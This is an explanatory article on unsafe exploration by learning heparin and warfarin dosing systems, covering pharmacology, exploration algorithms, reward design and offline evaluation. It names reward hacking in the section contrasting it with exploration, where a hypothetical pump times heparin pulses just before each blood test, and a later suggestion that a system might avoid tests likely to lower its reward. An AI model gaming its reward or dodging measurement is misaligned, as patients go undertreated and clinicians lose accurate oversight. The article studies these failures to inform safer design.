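# Unsafe exploration by continuously learning drug-dosing devices

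## The heparin pump example and the terms needed to follow it

Unsafe exploration occurs when a machine that learns by trial and error causes harm through its trials. Drug-dosing devices that keep learning while they treat patients pose this risk, because they may try a dose they have little evidence about in order to improve. The usual example is a pump that delivers heparin, a fast-acting injected drug that slows blood clotting. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) describe an automated, continuously learning heparin infusion that starts giving dangerously large boluses (doses delivered all at once) to bring a clotting test result under control quickly.

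The heparin pump is imaginary. A team of mostly clinicians and modellers from Exeter and Taunton in England based it on research in which a computer had learned heparin doses from old patient records. They call their scenarios hypothetical and the problems behind them "merely theoretical in medicine", though they add that researchers had already seen such problems in software test environments. The pump illustrates unsafe exploration, one of eleven safety issues in their table. They class it as a long-term issue because autonomous systems seemed a long way from practical use. The example can therefore show how a harm might come about, but it is not evidence of how often a real device would cause that harm, or whether one ever would.

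The category of unsafe exploration came from outside medicine. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five problems that can lead machine-learning systems to cause accidents, and Challen and colleagues included all five in their table. Amodei and colleagues define exploration as taking actions that don't look ideal on present information but help the system learn about its surroundings. These actions can be dangerous because the system doesn't understand their effects well. In a video game, the system may lose only a few points, but the paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues also see more potential for harm when a system acts directly instead of advising a person, because people may be unable to correct it.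 This concern applies to a pump that sets its own doses.

### Treatment with heparin

Heparin works by speeding up antithrombin, a protein in the blood that disables the enzymes that build a clot. The example uses unfractionated heparin, the older form, which staff usually infuse into a vein. Newer anticoagulants have replaced it in much of its use, but Reardon, Pasalic and colleagues (2026), in *Heparin Anticoagulant Therapy and Its Monitoring*, still favour it where doctors need an effect they can adjust quickly and reverse. According to Gouin-Thibault, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Management of Therapeutic-intensity Unfractionated Heparin*, its use has shrunk to patients in heart surgery, patients in intensive care and patients with severe kidney impairment. Many of these patients are at high risk of both bleeding and clotting at the same time, so the imaginary pump would have little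 room to give too much or too little.

Treatment usually starts with a bolus and continues with an infusion, a steady flow into the vein. Heparin binds to many proteins besides antithrombin, and the heparin bound to them does not help prevent clots. The bolus fills those other binding sites so that the drug takes effect quickly. The infusion then replaces the heparin that the body clears.

A common protocol sets the bolus and the infusion rate by body weight: 80 units per kilogram, then 18 units per kilogram per hour. For a 70 kg patient, that is 5,600 units followed by 1,260 units an hour (Smythe, Priziola and colleagues, 2016, *Guidance for the practical management of the heparin anticoagulants*). These per-kilogram doses come from a 1993 trial in 115 patients, which compared them with a fixed regimen of 5,000 units followed by 1,000 units an hour. Clots recurred about five times as often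 under the fixed regimen, although with so few patients the confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 21.9.

Staff then check how strongly the drug is acting, usually with a blood test called the activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT). It measures how many seconds a plasma sample takes to clot after the laboratory triggers clotting. A longer time means a stronger effect. Staff compare the result with a therapeutic range, the band of values they are aiming for, and change the infusion or give another bolus. Smythe and colleagues suggest testing every six hours until two results in a row fall within range, then once a day. *Heparin Sodium Injection, USP* (2024), the label approved by the US drug regulator, the FDA, calls for testing about every four hours early in treatment.

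Part of the reason for waiting is that the drug level takes time to steady during an infusion, generally four or five half-lives. A half-life is the time the body needs to clear half of the drug present. *Individual variation in unfractionated heparin dosing after pediatric cardiac surgery* (2020) estimates that heparin takes between two and ten hours to reach a steady level. A pump that relied on the aPTT would learn about the effects of its doses slowly, and from very few measurements per patient.

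Those numbers are also uncertain. The studies in which computers learned heparin dosing use a therapeutic range of 60 to 100 seconds, while the 1993 trial used 46 to 79. Laboratories use more than 300 combinations of reagent and instrument, which give different readings for the same amount of heparin, so professional bodies tell each hospital to set its own range. Gouin-Thibault and colleagues argue that nobody has properly validated the ranges now in use.

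The half-life matters most for the pump example because heparin's half-life varies. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Heparin Dosing* (He and Mintz, 2023) gives a range of 60 to 90 minutes for most cases, with extremes of 30 minutes and two and a half hours, depending on the patient and the size of the dose. The dose matters because the body's fast route for removing heparin, which binds the drug to cells and proteins and breaks it down there, has a limited capacity. Once that route is full, the kidneys slowly remove the rest. A larger dose therefore acts more strongly and for longer than its size alone would suggest, as the pharmacology review *Anticoagulants* (2013) explains.

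The first and third columns below list three reference points from *What is the half-life of unfractionated heparin?* (Aird, 2022). The other columns are calculated for a 70 kg patient. The calculations leave out the infusion and treat each half-life as constant, although it shortens as the heparin level falls, so the last column is rough and probably too high for the largest dose.

| Bolus (units/kg) | Total at 70 kg | Half-life | Left after six hours |
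|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,750 units | 30 minutes | under 1 unit |
| 100 | 7,000 units | 60 minutes | about 110 units |
| 400 | 28,000 units | 150 minutes | about 5,300 units |

Raising the bolus from 100 to 400 units per kilogram quadruples the dose but multiplies the heparin left at the six-hour test by nearly fifty. After the largest bolus, roughly a whole standard bolus is still in the patient's body at that test, in addition to the heparin from the infusion. A pump that had learned the effect of ordinary boluses and extrapolated linearly to larger ones would badly underestimate how much remains.

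Too much heparin causes bleeding, which can be fatal and can start almost anywhere in the body, including inside the skull. Smythe and colleagues put the rate of major bleeding at 3% of patients in recent trials and 4.8% in ordinary practice, even with clinicians trying to dose correctly. Gross overdoses have also happened, and the FDA label carries a warning about children who bled to death after staff confused vials of heparin for injection with vials for flushing catheters.

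The antidote, protamine, can cause a severe fall in blood pressure and sometimes fatal allergic-type reactions. Staff may inject no more than 50 mg in any ten minutes, and each milligram neutralises about 100 units of heparin. Neutralising a 28,000-unit bolus at that rate would take most of an hour, or somewhat less in practice because the body is clearing heparin in the meantime.

Too little heparin lets clots grow or return. Gouin-Thibault and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which one group received heparin under the skin, at doses that left most of them below the target range at first. Eleven of those 57 patients (19.3%) had another clot, compared with 3 of the 58 (5.2%) who received heparin through a vein. Reaching the range quickly therefore matters clinically, and a large bolus is an obvious way to do it.

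The FDA label for heparin mentions a dose of 400 units per kilogram for long open-heart operations, where the surgical team can check clotting at the bedside within minutes and has protamine ready. The same bolus would be a serious overdose on a general ward.

### What it means for the pump to learn

A learning pump is appealing because the standard protocol leaves plenty of room for improvement. According to He and Mintz, about a third of patients on heparin get the wrong dose. Smythe and colleagues note that even when staff follow a dosing chart, more than a quarter of patients in clinical trials have aPTT results outside the range.

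Such a chart is a policy, a rule that turns information about a patient into a dose. One published chart adds 80 units an hour to the infusion when the aPTT is between 50 and 59 seconds. A nurse can carry out that policy with pencil and paper. A learning pump also has a policy, but a computer developed it by repeatedly adjusting the rule to make a certain number as large as possible.

That number is the reward. The pump's designers might award one point for each aPTT result between 60 and 100 seconds and nothing for any other result, so that the best policy is the one that collects the most points over a course of treatment. Clinicians care about clots and bleeds, but few patients have either, whereas an aPTT result arrives every few hours. The test is a rough stand-in for what happens to the patient, however, so a pump could earn every point without doing its patients much good. Patients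 with an aPTT above the range would be expected to bleed more often, but in one trial that Smythe and colleagues cite, 8.6% of them bled, against 12.3% of patients without a result above the range.

Exploration means choosing an action partly to learn from its result. Suppose the pump has treated 500 patients with boluses close to 80 units per kilogram and nobody with 120. If it always picks the dose with the best results so far, it may never learn anything about 120. If it gives the next patient 120 partly to learn how well that dose works, it is exploring, whatever the patient's outcome.

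Amodei and colleagues want to prevent exploratory actions whose harm or irreversibility outweighs the long-term value of exploring. This standard fits a robot better than a hospital, because the owner who loses a vase to the robot's exploration also gets the better-trained robot. In the hospital, an exploratory dose can make patient 501 bleed, while what the pump learns from it benefits patient 502.

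A locked model does not change after release unless its maker issues an update. A locked pump could have learned its policy without exploring on patients, by trying extreme doses in a simulator, and it would treat two identical patients identically on its first day and its last. A continuously learning device changes its dosing rule during use, in response to new patients' data. *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* (Challen, 2019) similarly distinguishes systems that are periodically retrained from systems that actively learn from their earlier decisions. Periodic retraining is compatible with a locked model because someone can examine each new version before it reaches a patient. The pump in the scenario changes without that review.

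A "locked" device can still give different patients different doses. A method proposed by He and Mintz, for example, fits a model of heparin clearance to one patient's own aPTT results and recalculates the coming doses whenever a new result arrives. The procedure for choosing doses does not change, and the estimation starts over with the next patient. The pump that Challen and colleagues imagine changes the procedure itself, so what happened to Monday's patients alters the bolus that Tuesday's patients receive.

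The difference matters for safety. If a device misjudges how quickly one patient clears heparin, that patient may come to harm, but the next aPTT may reveal the mistake. If it adopts a bad strategy, it will use that strategy on everyone it treats afterwards, and if its maker pools data across hospitals, every other pump will use it too. A device that only updates its estimate of one patient can still explore, for instance by changing the infusion rate slightly to see how the aPTT responds, but then the patient who bears the risk is also the one who stands to benefit.

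### The difference from reward hacking

Challen and colleagues use the same pump to illustrate a second failure, reward hacking, which people often confuse with the first. In reward hacking, a system finds a way to collect its reward without achieving what the designers wanted. In this example, the pump happens to learn to give a pulse of heparin just before each aPTT test. The result falls within range and the pump earns its reward, but the patient never gets stable control.

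The trick is quite feasible because heparin clears quickly. A small bolus of 25 units per kilogram has a half-life of about 30 minutes, so less than 2% of it remains after three hours. If tests were six hours apart and the pump gave little heparin beyond the pulses, the patient would spend at least half the time with almost no protection against clots.

Amodei and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from unsafe exploration by the cause of the harm. In reward hacking, the designers have specified the wrong objective, so harm follows even with perfect learning and unlimited data. A perfect model of heparin's effects would only help the pump time its pulses to meet that objective. In unsafe exploration, the objective is right and the system would behave well if its beliefs were accurate, but it causes harm by acting before it has the evidence it needs.

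A remedy for one problem can be useless against the other. Drawing blood at times the pump cannot predict would defeat the pulse trick, but it would not stop the pump from experimenting with 400 units per kilogram. A ceiling on bolus size would prevent that experiment but not the small pulses.

By this test, the heparin example fits its own category slightly awkwardly. In the table, the pump uses large boluses "to achieve rapid aPTT control", which reads as if it had already learned that they work. If the reward depends only on the aPTT and not on bleeding, a pump with complete information might still give them, and the fault would then be in the objective. The example in the body of the article fits better. There the system experiments with heparin doses to improve on its current behaviour, and Challen and colleagues ask how to set limits against overdosing and which changes of strategy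 are safe to explore.

A real pump could move from one failure to the other. It might try an oversized bolus once as an experiment, get a good aPTT and no bleed that time, and then keep using that dose because its reward includes no penalty for it. The log of delivered doses would look the same at both stages. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know what result the pump's software predicted for each bolus and how uncertain that prediction was.

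## Why a learning system tries dangerously large doses

A pump could give a dangerously large bolus even if all its software worked as designed. Its rule for exploring may favour untried doses. Its reward may penalise a gross overdose no more than a slight one, and the blood test may come too late to show how much heparin the patient has had. One widely used search method also tends to pick doses at the ends of the range the designers allow.

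### Rules for exploring

The simplest exploration rule, called epsilon-greedy, usually gives the dose with the best expected result but occasionally picks one at random. Epsilon is the share of decisions made at random. If a pump has six bolus sizes and picks at random in 10% of its decisions, chance alone produces the largest bolus in one decision out of 60, or about 67 times in 4,000 decisions. That rate stays the same however badly the largest bolus has turned out before.

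Random choice works well in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, as long as mistakes do no harm. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, note that much of the field's success came in games and simulated robotics, where exploration is fast and unconstrained. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The proof that it finds the best policy requires the system to try every action in every situation infinitely often. For a heparin pump, that would include trying the largest bolus on patients who are already bleeding. Liu, Ngiam and Feng (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support*, call it unethical to find doses for sepsis patients by trial and error. They suggest that this is partly why clinical researchers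 seldom use methods that need new trials after every change of policy.

More efficient rules direct exploration toward options with little evidence. One such rule, the upper confidence bound, takes the estimated score of each dose, adds a bonus for uncertainty and picks the highest total. In a hypothetical example, the standard dose scores 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.05, because the pump has given it hundreds of times. A much larger dose, which the pump has never given, scores 0.3 with an uncertainty of 0.5. If the bonus is twice the uncertainty, the totals are 0.7 and 1.3, so the pump gives the larger dose even though that dose has half the estimated score.

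A bonus of twice the uncertainty is modest compared with the one in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* (Dastin-van Rijn and Widge, 2025), which used a standard version of the rule on simulated brain stimulation. In that version, the multiplier on the uncertainty grows with the number of trials. By the paper's formula, it rises from about 3.4 at the start to about 7.4 after 1,200 trials, the length of the paper's runs. The multiplier grows to guarantee mathematically that the average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero in the long run. With a multiplier of 3.4, the pump in the example would choose the large dose even if its estimated score were −0.9.

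An uncertainty of 0.5 means that the large dose could be much better or much worse than its estimate, but the bonus reflects only the chance that it is better. This optimism makes sense for a company testing web page layouts, which loses a few sales to a bad layout and drops it the next day. It is dangerous for a patient, who could bleed into the brain on the first trial and would not benefit from the long-run guarantee.

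The pump's next choice depends heavily on that first patient's result. Suppose individual results for a dose typically vary by 0.5 around its true average. If the first patient's result is −1, the standard statistical update lowers the large dose's estimate to −0.35 and its uncertainty to 0.35. The total, which is still the estimate plus twice the uncertainty, falls to 0.36, and the pump returns to the standard dose. If the result is 1, the estimate rises to 0.65 and the total to 1.36, so a single lucky result is enough for the next patient to get the large dose as well.

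Thompson sampling also uses chance, but weights it by the evidence. For each dose, the pump draws a random value from the range of plausible scores, then gives the dose with the highest draw. If the uncertainties in the example are standard deviations of bell curves, the pump chooses the large dose about 28% of the time. After one result of −1, that falls to about 0.4%. Thompson sampling is therefore less risky for the next patient than the upper confidence bound, which would be certain to give that patient the large dose. Even so, more than a quarter of patients would get the untried dose until some results came in.

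A pump can also pick an untried dose without any exploration rule. Liu and colleagues explain that Q-learning often overestimates rewards because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates, which noise is likely to have pushed up. Suppose that the standard dose is worth 0.6, five untried doses are each worth 0.3, and the pump's estimates of the untried doses have independent errors of about 0.5. The highest of those five estimates will average about 0.88, so the pump would often choose an untried dose even with its exploration rate set to zero.

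Some algorithms explore only doses that already have evidence of safety. He and Mintz argue that for heparin, these algorithms still need a lot of exploration to perform well, which could delay effective treatment or harm patients.

### A reward that ignores the size of an overdose

A bad result should teach the pump to avoid a dose, and a very bad result should teach it more strongly. Whether this happens depends on the reward. Nemati, Ghassemi and Clifford (2016), in *Optimal Medication Dosing from Suboptimal Clinical Examples*, wanted to maximise the share of time that patients spend with an aPTT between 60 and 100 seconds. Their system learned from hospital records and never dosed anyone, but its reward is one that a real pump might plausibly use:

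r = 2/(1 + exp(−(aPTT − 60))) − 2/(1 + exp(−(aPTT − 100))) − 1

Each fraction rises smoothly from 0 to 2, the first as the aPTT passes 60 seconds and the second as it passes 100 seconds. The formula subtracts the second fraction, so the reward is close to 1 inside the range, close to −1 outside it, and zero at the two limits.

| aPTT (seconds) | Reward |
|---|---|
| 40 | −1.00 |
| 55 | −0.99 |
| 80 | 1.00 |
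| 95 | 0.99 |
| 105 | −0.99 |
| 120 | −1.00 |
| 200 | −1.00 |

An aPTT of 200 seconds scores only about four billionths of a point lower than one of 120. A patient at 120 seconds is slightly over the range and may need only a small cut in the infusion, but one at 200 seconds is at serious risk of bleeding. The formula also scores 200 seconds the same as 40, so a pump that maximised this reward would treat a gross overdose as no worse than a moderate underdose.

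This flat penalty can give a reckless dose a higher average reward than a standard one. Suppose that a standard bolus puts 40% of patients in range and leaves the rest at 50 seconds, while a very large one puts 45% in range and sends the rest to 200 seconds. The average reward is −0.2 for the standard bolus and −0.1 for the large one, so the pump selects the large one. If the designers also subtracted 0.01 for every second above 100, each patient at 200 seconds would score −2. The large bolus would then average −0.65, while the standard bolus would stay at −0.2.

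With this formula, results from slightly smaller doses also would not warn the pump that it is about to go too far. As the pump raises its dose little by little, the reward stays near its maximum up to 95 seconds and then drops by almost two points over the next ten. Beyond that the reward is flat again, so the pump learns no more from a patient harmed by a huge dose than from one who went slightly over.

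In principle, a gross overdose should still lose more reward than a smaller one, because the patient takes longer to come back into range. But even this difference can be lost in the records. Nemati and colleagues arranged their data by the hour and carried each aPTT result forward until the next one. If one patient returned to range an hour after a test and another took five hours, their records would look the same as long as both were in range at the next test.

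Designers could reward survival or the absence of bleeding instead of an aPTT result. Riachi and colleagues describe a sepsis study that did something similar, giving 100 points if a patient lived and −100 if the patient died. They warn that a reward given only at the end of treatment requires more data and makes it harder to tell which decision led to the outcome. A pump that learns by treating people would have to treat more patients to get that data. Rewarding aPTT results speeds up learning but leaves out most of what makes an overdose dangerous.

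Strictly, a flat penalty is a flaw in the objective, which Amodei and colleagues distinguish from unsafe exploration, but in a working pump the two would combine. The highest possible reward under this formula is 1, so no patient could produce the total of 1.3 given to the untried dose in the earlier example. Even if that total were capped at 1, the pump would still choose the untried dose, because the standard dose totals only 0.7. The lowest possible reward is −1, however much the patient bleeds.

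### Blood tests that come too late

Even a well-designed reward can depend only on what the pump measures. He and Mintz point out that nobody can directly observe the heparin concentration in a patient's body, so clinicians adjust doses based on noisy laboratory tests. These tests are hours apart, and heparin levels can rise and fall substantially between them.

Take an 80 kg patient on the standard protocol, who receives a 6,400-unit bolus and then 1,440 units an hour. Suppose the pump tries a bolus of 20,000 units instead, about three times as much. A one-compartment model gives a rough idea of how much heparin remains. It treats the body as a single, well-mixed container that loses a fixed fraction of its heparin every hour:

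A = B × 2^(−t/h) + (R × h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

A is the number of units in the body t hours after the bolus, B is the bolus, R is the hourly infusion and h is the half-life in hours. The natural logarithm of 2, written ln 2, is about 0.693. The first part of the formula gives what is left of the bolus, and the second gives what has built up from the infusion.

| Bolus and half-life | At the start | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours |
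|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 units, 1 hour | 6,400 | 3,158 | 2,348 | 2,145 |
| 20,000 units, 1 hour | 20,000 | 6,558 | 3,198 | 2,358 |
| 6,400 units, 2 hours | 6,400 | 5,277 | 4,716 | 4,436 |
| 20,000 units, 2 hours | 20,000 | 12,077 | 8,116 | 6,136 |

With a half-life of one hour, only a sixty-fourth of the heparin in either bolus is left at the six-hour test, which is 100 units from the standard bolus and about 313 from the large one. The infusion adds roughly 2,045 units in both cases, so the totals differ by 10%, which a noisy test could easily miss. But two hours after the bolus, the overdosed patient had more than twice as much heparin as the other.

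Clinicians rely on this fast clearance when they reverse heparin. Nutescu, Burnett and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmacology of anticoagulants used in the treatment of venous thromboembolism*, advise counting only the last two to two and a half hours of an infusion when calculating the antidote dose. The same clearance would mislead a learning pump. If a patient did not bleed after a 20,000-unit bolus, the pump would record a good aPTT. It would then rate that dose more highly and with less uncertainty, and each further patient who cleared the drug quickly would reinforce the error.

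The model assumes that heparin mixes instantly and has a constant half-life, and it tracks units of drug without predicting the resulting aPTT. The constant half-life is the most important simplification, because heparin's half-life increases with dose. A bolus of 20,000 units is 250 units per kilogram for this patient, midway between Aird's reference points of 100 and 400, so a half-life of two hours is more realistic than one hour.

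With a two-hour half-life, about 6,136 units remain at the six-hour test, nearly three times the amount in a patient who received the standard bolus and clears heparin at the usual rate. This estimate is probably too high, because the model also applies the slower clearance to the infusion and does not speed it up as the level falls. The aPTT should still be clearly raised. But by then the patient has had far too much heparin in the body for six hours, and the pump can respond only to what remains.

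A pump can also mistake the cause of a raised aPTT, because it cannot tell from the aPTT alone whether a dose was too large or the patient was slow to clear it. In the table, a patient with a two-hour half-life has 4,436 units at six hours after a standard bolus. The total would be the same after a 20,000-unit bolus if the half-life were about 94 minutes. Nemati and colleagues describe the general problem as credit assignment: several decisions contribute to each outcome, so it is hard to tell which to credit or blame. Here, the bolus and six hours of infusion all affect the first aPTT.

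Results from ordinary doses can also hide differences between patients. According to *Tinzaparin and other low-molecular-weight heparins*, poor kidney function doesn't affect how patients clear low doses of heparin, but it makes the drug build up at higher doses, whose clearance depends more on the kidneys. A patient with failing kidneys and one with healthy kidneys could respond identically to a small bolus and very differently to a large one. Many patients who still receive this form of heparin have severe kidney impairment, so the difference could often matter.

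An earlier test would make the overdose easier to see. At four hours, the two patients with a one-hour half-life differ by 36%, and at two hours by more than 100%. But until the drug level steadies, even a correct bolus gives a high reading, so a pump would have to compare each early result with the level predicted for that time. A designer might let the pump order its own tests, but Riachi and colleagues suggest that such a system might avoid tests likely to show bad results, because those results lower its reward.

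### The edges of the dose range

Bayesian optimisation is a common way to search for a good setting when each trial takes a lot of time or resources. It usually relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses past results to predict the outcome of every possible setting and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. A rule such as the upper confidence bound then picks the next setting to try, and the model is updated with the result. The method suits dosing because it can learn from few trials, but it tends to test extreme settings.

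Any rule that rewards uncertainty keeps returning to the highest and lowest doses, because they can have tested neighbours on only one side. Each result makes the model more certain about nearby settings, so a setting in the middle of the range benefits from results on both sides. In a common version of the model, a "length scale" controls how far a result informs its surroundings. Ignoring measurement noise, a single tested neighbour one length scale away reduces the variance of a prediction (the uncertainty squared) to 63% of its starting value. A second neighbour at the same distance on the other side reduces it to 35%.

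Dastin-van Rijn and Widge found that the gap between the edges and the middle widens as results accumulate, because the system learns about the middle sooner. The gap also widens when the model assumes a smoother response and when the system adjusts more settings at once. A pump that tuned its bolus size, infusion rate and test times together would therefore have a worse problem than one that tuned only the bolus.

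The researchers studied the consequences in simulated brain stimulation, without drugs or patients. The optimiser adjusted the strength and length of electrical pulses over eight sessions of 150 trials. The simulated benefit ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 times the standard deviation of the measurement noise, so a single trial gave little evidence of whether a setting worked. The researchers tried five rules for choosing settings and scored each run by the true benefit of the setting it finally recommended, as a fraction of the best available benefit.

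When the benefit was more than 0.3 times the noise, every rule scored above 0.8 by the end. When it was 0.1 times the noise, only two of the five rules beat random selection. The upper confidence bound and a purely uncertainty-seeking rule picked the edges most often. Runs with more edge samples tended to end with worse scores, but edge sampling accounted for only about 17% of the variation between runs.

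Dastin-van Rijn and Widge then changed the model so that it assigned no uncertainty to the edges and predicted no benefit there, so there was nothing to gain from testing them. The best score early in the search rose from 0.073 to 0.647. For the weakest benefit, 0.1 times the noise, the best score rose from 0.223 to 0.702. After this change, the upper confidence bound became the best rule overall.

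The test somewhat favoured the correction because the researchers had built their simulated responses to fall to zero at zero stimulation and at the safety limit, which made the corrected model's assumption about those edges true. They acknowledge that the corrected model could not find a best setting exactly on an edge. Designers would need good reason to believe that the best heparin bolus is well inside the permitted range before building that assumption into a pump.

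Even without the correction, the optimiser never exceeded the safety limit, because the researchers gave it each simulated patient's true limit, which no hospital knows in advance, and did not let it choose anything higher. It still spent many trials right at that limit, where they expected stimulation to cause unpleasant effects, or at zero, where stimulation did nothing. A heparin pump with a ceiling of 150 units per kilogram could behave the same way, repeatedly giving either the full 150 or nothing. The full dose might overdose a patient who clears heparin slowly, and giving none leaves a patient exposed to clots.

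Oversampling might be milder for heparin than in these simulations. It was generally worst when the benefit was small compared with the noise, and heparin has a strong effect on the aPTT. But a pump that learned directly from bleeding and clots would be closer to the simulated cases where oversampling was worst, because those outcomes are rare and depend on much besides the dose.

### A policy that overshoots without exploring

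A system that has stopped exploring may also give a patient too much of a drug. *Simulating clinical trials for model-informed precision dosing* (Augustin, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) tested three dosing methods on 1,000 simulated patients taking warfarin, an anticoagulant tablet that works over days. The target INR was 2.5. The INR is a ratio that compares the time a patient's blood takes to clot with the time for a reference sample, and a high value means a risk of bleeding.

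One method used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates the rewards. It learned its policy beforehand by treating simulated patients, and the policy stayed fixed during the 19-day trial. Each day it set the dose from the patient's age, two genes and latest INR. Its doses put 65.1% of patients above the therapeutic range at some point, though 65.8% were within range on the last day.

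The overshoot was part of the policy's strategy. Patients of the same age with the same genes can respond very differently to warfarin, and the policy could not tell them apart on the first day. It started with a dose high enough to bring the weakest responders into the target range, which was too much for the strongest, and cut the dose sharply once the INR rose. All three patients described in detail in the paper began on more than 20 mg a day, and two soon dropped to about 3 mg.

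A high first dose is not necessarily bad. A second method, which fitted a pharmacological model to each patient's own results, started the same three patients on 30 mg and overshot in 95.9% of the 1,000 patients. Yet its highest INR was 4.91, and it had the most patients in range at the end. The highest INR under the reinforcement-learning policy was 29.03, so the size of that policy's worst overshoots was a bigger concern than how often it overshot.

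Augustin and colleagues attribute those extreme cases to training in which high INRs rarely came up, so the policy had barely tested how to respond to them. It raised the dose to 5 mg once the INR passed about 4.3 for one of the patient types they examined, and about 5.05 for another. The extra warfarin raised the INR further, which kept it in the range where the policy's doses were wrong.

The training had included epsilon-greedy exploration, but warfarin's effects can take up to ten days to appear, and the method assumed that each INR depended only on the previous day's INR and dose. Isolated random doses seldom kept the INR high enough for long enough for the policy to learn about high INRs. The researchers had also left out the safety stops of a real trial to expose weaknesses like this one, whereas a doctor would have stopped the warfarin long before the INR reached 29.

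Turning off exploration at the bedside would not have changed these doses, because the policy was already fixed when the first simulated patient arrived. More exploration during training, when a high INR harmed nobody, might have prevented the worst doses.

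## Learning to dose without experimenting on patients

Clinicians have already given heparin at many different doses, and hospitals have recorded what happened next. Offline learning builds a dosing policy from those records without experimenting on patients. However, it can learn only from the doses clinicians chose, often for reasons they did not write down.

The records contain many poor doses to learn from. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* cites an analysis in which up to two-thirds of patients at one institution received a suboptimal first dose of heparin.

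### From hospital records to a policy

Nemati and colleagues made an early attempt with heparin in 2016. They used the records of 4,470 patients from MIMIC, a public database of intensive care at a Boston hospital, and set aside a fifth of the patients for testing.

They divided up to 48 hours of each patient's treatment into hourly steps. Each step gave the computer one training example, made up of the patient's state, the dose, the reward and the patient's state an hour later. The state summarised what the hospital knew about the patient at that hour, including age, weight, recent heparin, aPTT, blood pressure and signs of kidney function. The researchers sorted the doses into six bands and calculated the reward from the aPTT with the formula that barely distinguishes a gross overdose from a slight one.

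The next step was to estimate the long-run value of each dose in each state. Nemati and colleagues used Q-learning, which looks for values that satisfy this equation on average:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the value of giving dose a in state s, and r is the reward that followed. The last term is the value of the best dose in the next state, s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A neural network starts with poor estimates of Q, and the computer goes through the records repeatedly, adjusting the network to bring the two sides of the equation closer together. The finished policy picks the dose with the highest Q. Raw laboratory values did not work well as states, so the researchers trained a second model to condense them into a few numbers.

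The last step is to evaluate the policy without giving its doses to anyone. The records don't directly show how well it would work, because the patients received other doses. As *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* points out, nobody knows the ideal heparin policy, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened under a policy other than the one used.

### Why agreement with good outcomes is weak evidence

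Nemati and colleagues compared each recorded dose with the dose their policy would have recommended. Patients whose clinicians stayed closest to the policy had the highest rewards. The average reward across all patients was negative, but in the closest group it became positive after a few dose adjustments. The researchers concluded that their approach performs better on average than clinical practice.

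A useless policy could produce the same pattern. Suppose a policy recommends the standard infusion rate for everyone. Half the patients respond normally, so their clinicians leave them on that rate, and 80% of their test results are in range. The other half have unstable clotting, so their clinicians keep changing the rate, and only 40% of their results are in range. Patients whose doses match the policy therefore have twice the share of results in range, although the policy caused none of the difference. Putting the unstable patients on the standard rate might have made them worse.

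Something like this may have happened in the heparin study. For the one patient that Nemati and colleagues describe in detail, the policy's recommendation starts slightly above the average dose and settles at the average, while the clinicians stop and restart the infusion to correct an overdose. The researchers acknowledge that the reasons for treatment decisions are often unknown and that the records may lack important information.

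In 2018, Lin, Stanley and colleagues published *A Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient Approach to Medication Dosing and Surveillance*, which tried to address the objection that patients whose doses were closest to a policy's recommendations were simply healthier. They used 2,598 patients from MIMIC and 2,310 from Emory, a hospital system in Atlanta, and trained a policy that could recommend any dose instead of choosing from a few bands. They then used regression to adjust for differences such as age, weight and severity of illness. Rewards still fell as the recorded doses moved further from the policy's.

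They also looked at actual complications at Emory. Patients who received less heparin than the policy recommended had more clots, and patients who received more had more bleeding. Both associations were statistically significant, but they are weak evidence that the policy's doses were right. Bleeding rises with the dose, so even if a bad policy recommended 500 units an hour for everyone, patients who received more than that would still bleed more often than patients who received less.

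Regression can also adjust only for what researchers have measured. A clinician might reduce the heparin because a patient looks pale or is about to have a procedure, and the data may not include either reason. Lin and colleagues planned to read patients' charts to find out why some recommendations differed so much from the doses clinicians gave.

Their policy scored well on average but responded badly to overdoses. Hospital protocols call for staff to stop the infusion at once after an overdose, but the policy changed its doses too gradually to recommend this. The researchers suspected that the reward was the cause and suggested penalising overdoses more heavily in patients at risk of bleeding.

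### Reweighting the records

Researchers can also estimate a policy's results by giving more weight to the records that resemble what it would have done. This is a form of off-policy evaluation, which means judging one policy with data collected under another. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical decision making under uncertainty*, explain the usual weight:

weight = (chance that the new policy gives the recorded dose) / (chance that the clinician gave it)

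Suppose clinicians gave a certain kind of patient a low dose 80% of the time and a high dose 20% of the time, while the new policy would always give the high dose. Records with the low dose get a weight of 0, and records with the high dose get a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, so the 20 of every 100 patients who got the high dose represent all 100.

This works only if the clinicians based their choice on information in the record. If they reserved the high dose for patients who looked robust, and did not record that impression, those 20 patients do not represent the other 80. The researchers also need to know how likely the clinicians were to give each dose. Clinicians do not record these probabilities, so another model has to estimate them, and models that fit the records equally well can give very different estimates.

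Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by training several such models and combining their answers, which cut the error in estimated rewards by 25%. They measured that error on partly synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. They also applied their methods to the first heparin dose, with a reward of 1 if the aPTT was in range six hours later. Across their datasets, their policies earned 1% to 3% more reward than those from existing methods.

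For heparin, the MIMIC database held records of 4,761 suitable adults, but only 2,981 had an aPTT result at six hours. After the researchers removed patients who had missing information or had been transferred from other hospitals, 1,378 remained. A policy learned from those patients may not suit the kinds of patients the researchers excluded.

### Doses that clinicians seldom or never gave

Reweighting also requires overlap, meaning that clinicians must sometimes have given every dose that the new policy might give. If nobody in the records received a bolus of 250 units per kilogram, researchers have no outcomes to reweight for that dose. If only one in a hundred similar patients received it, that patient gets a weight of 100, and one good outcome that happened by chance can make the dose look excellent. Researchers can cap the weights to make the estimate less variable, but this biases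 it.

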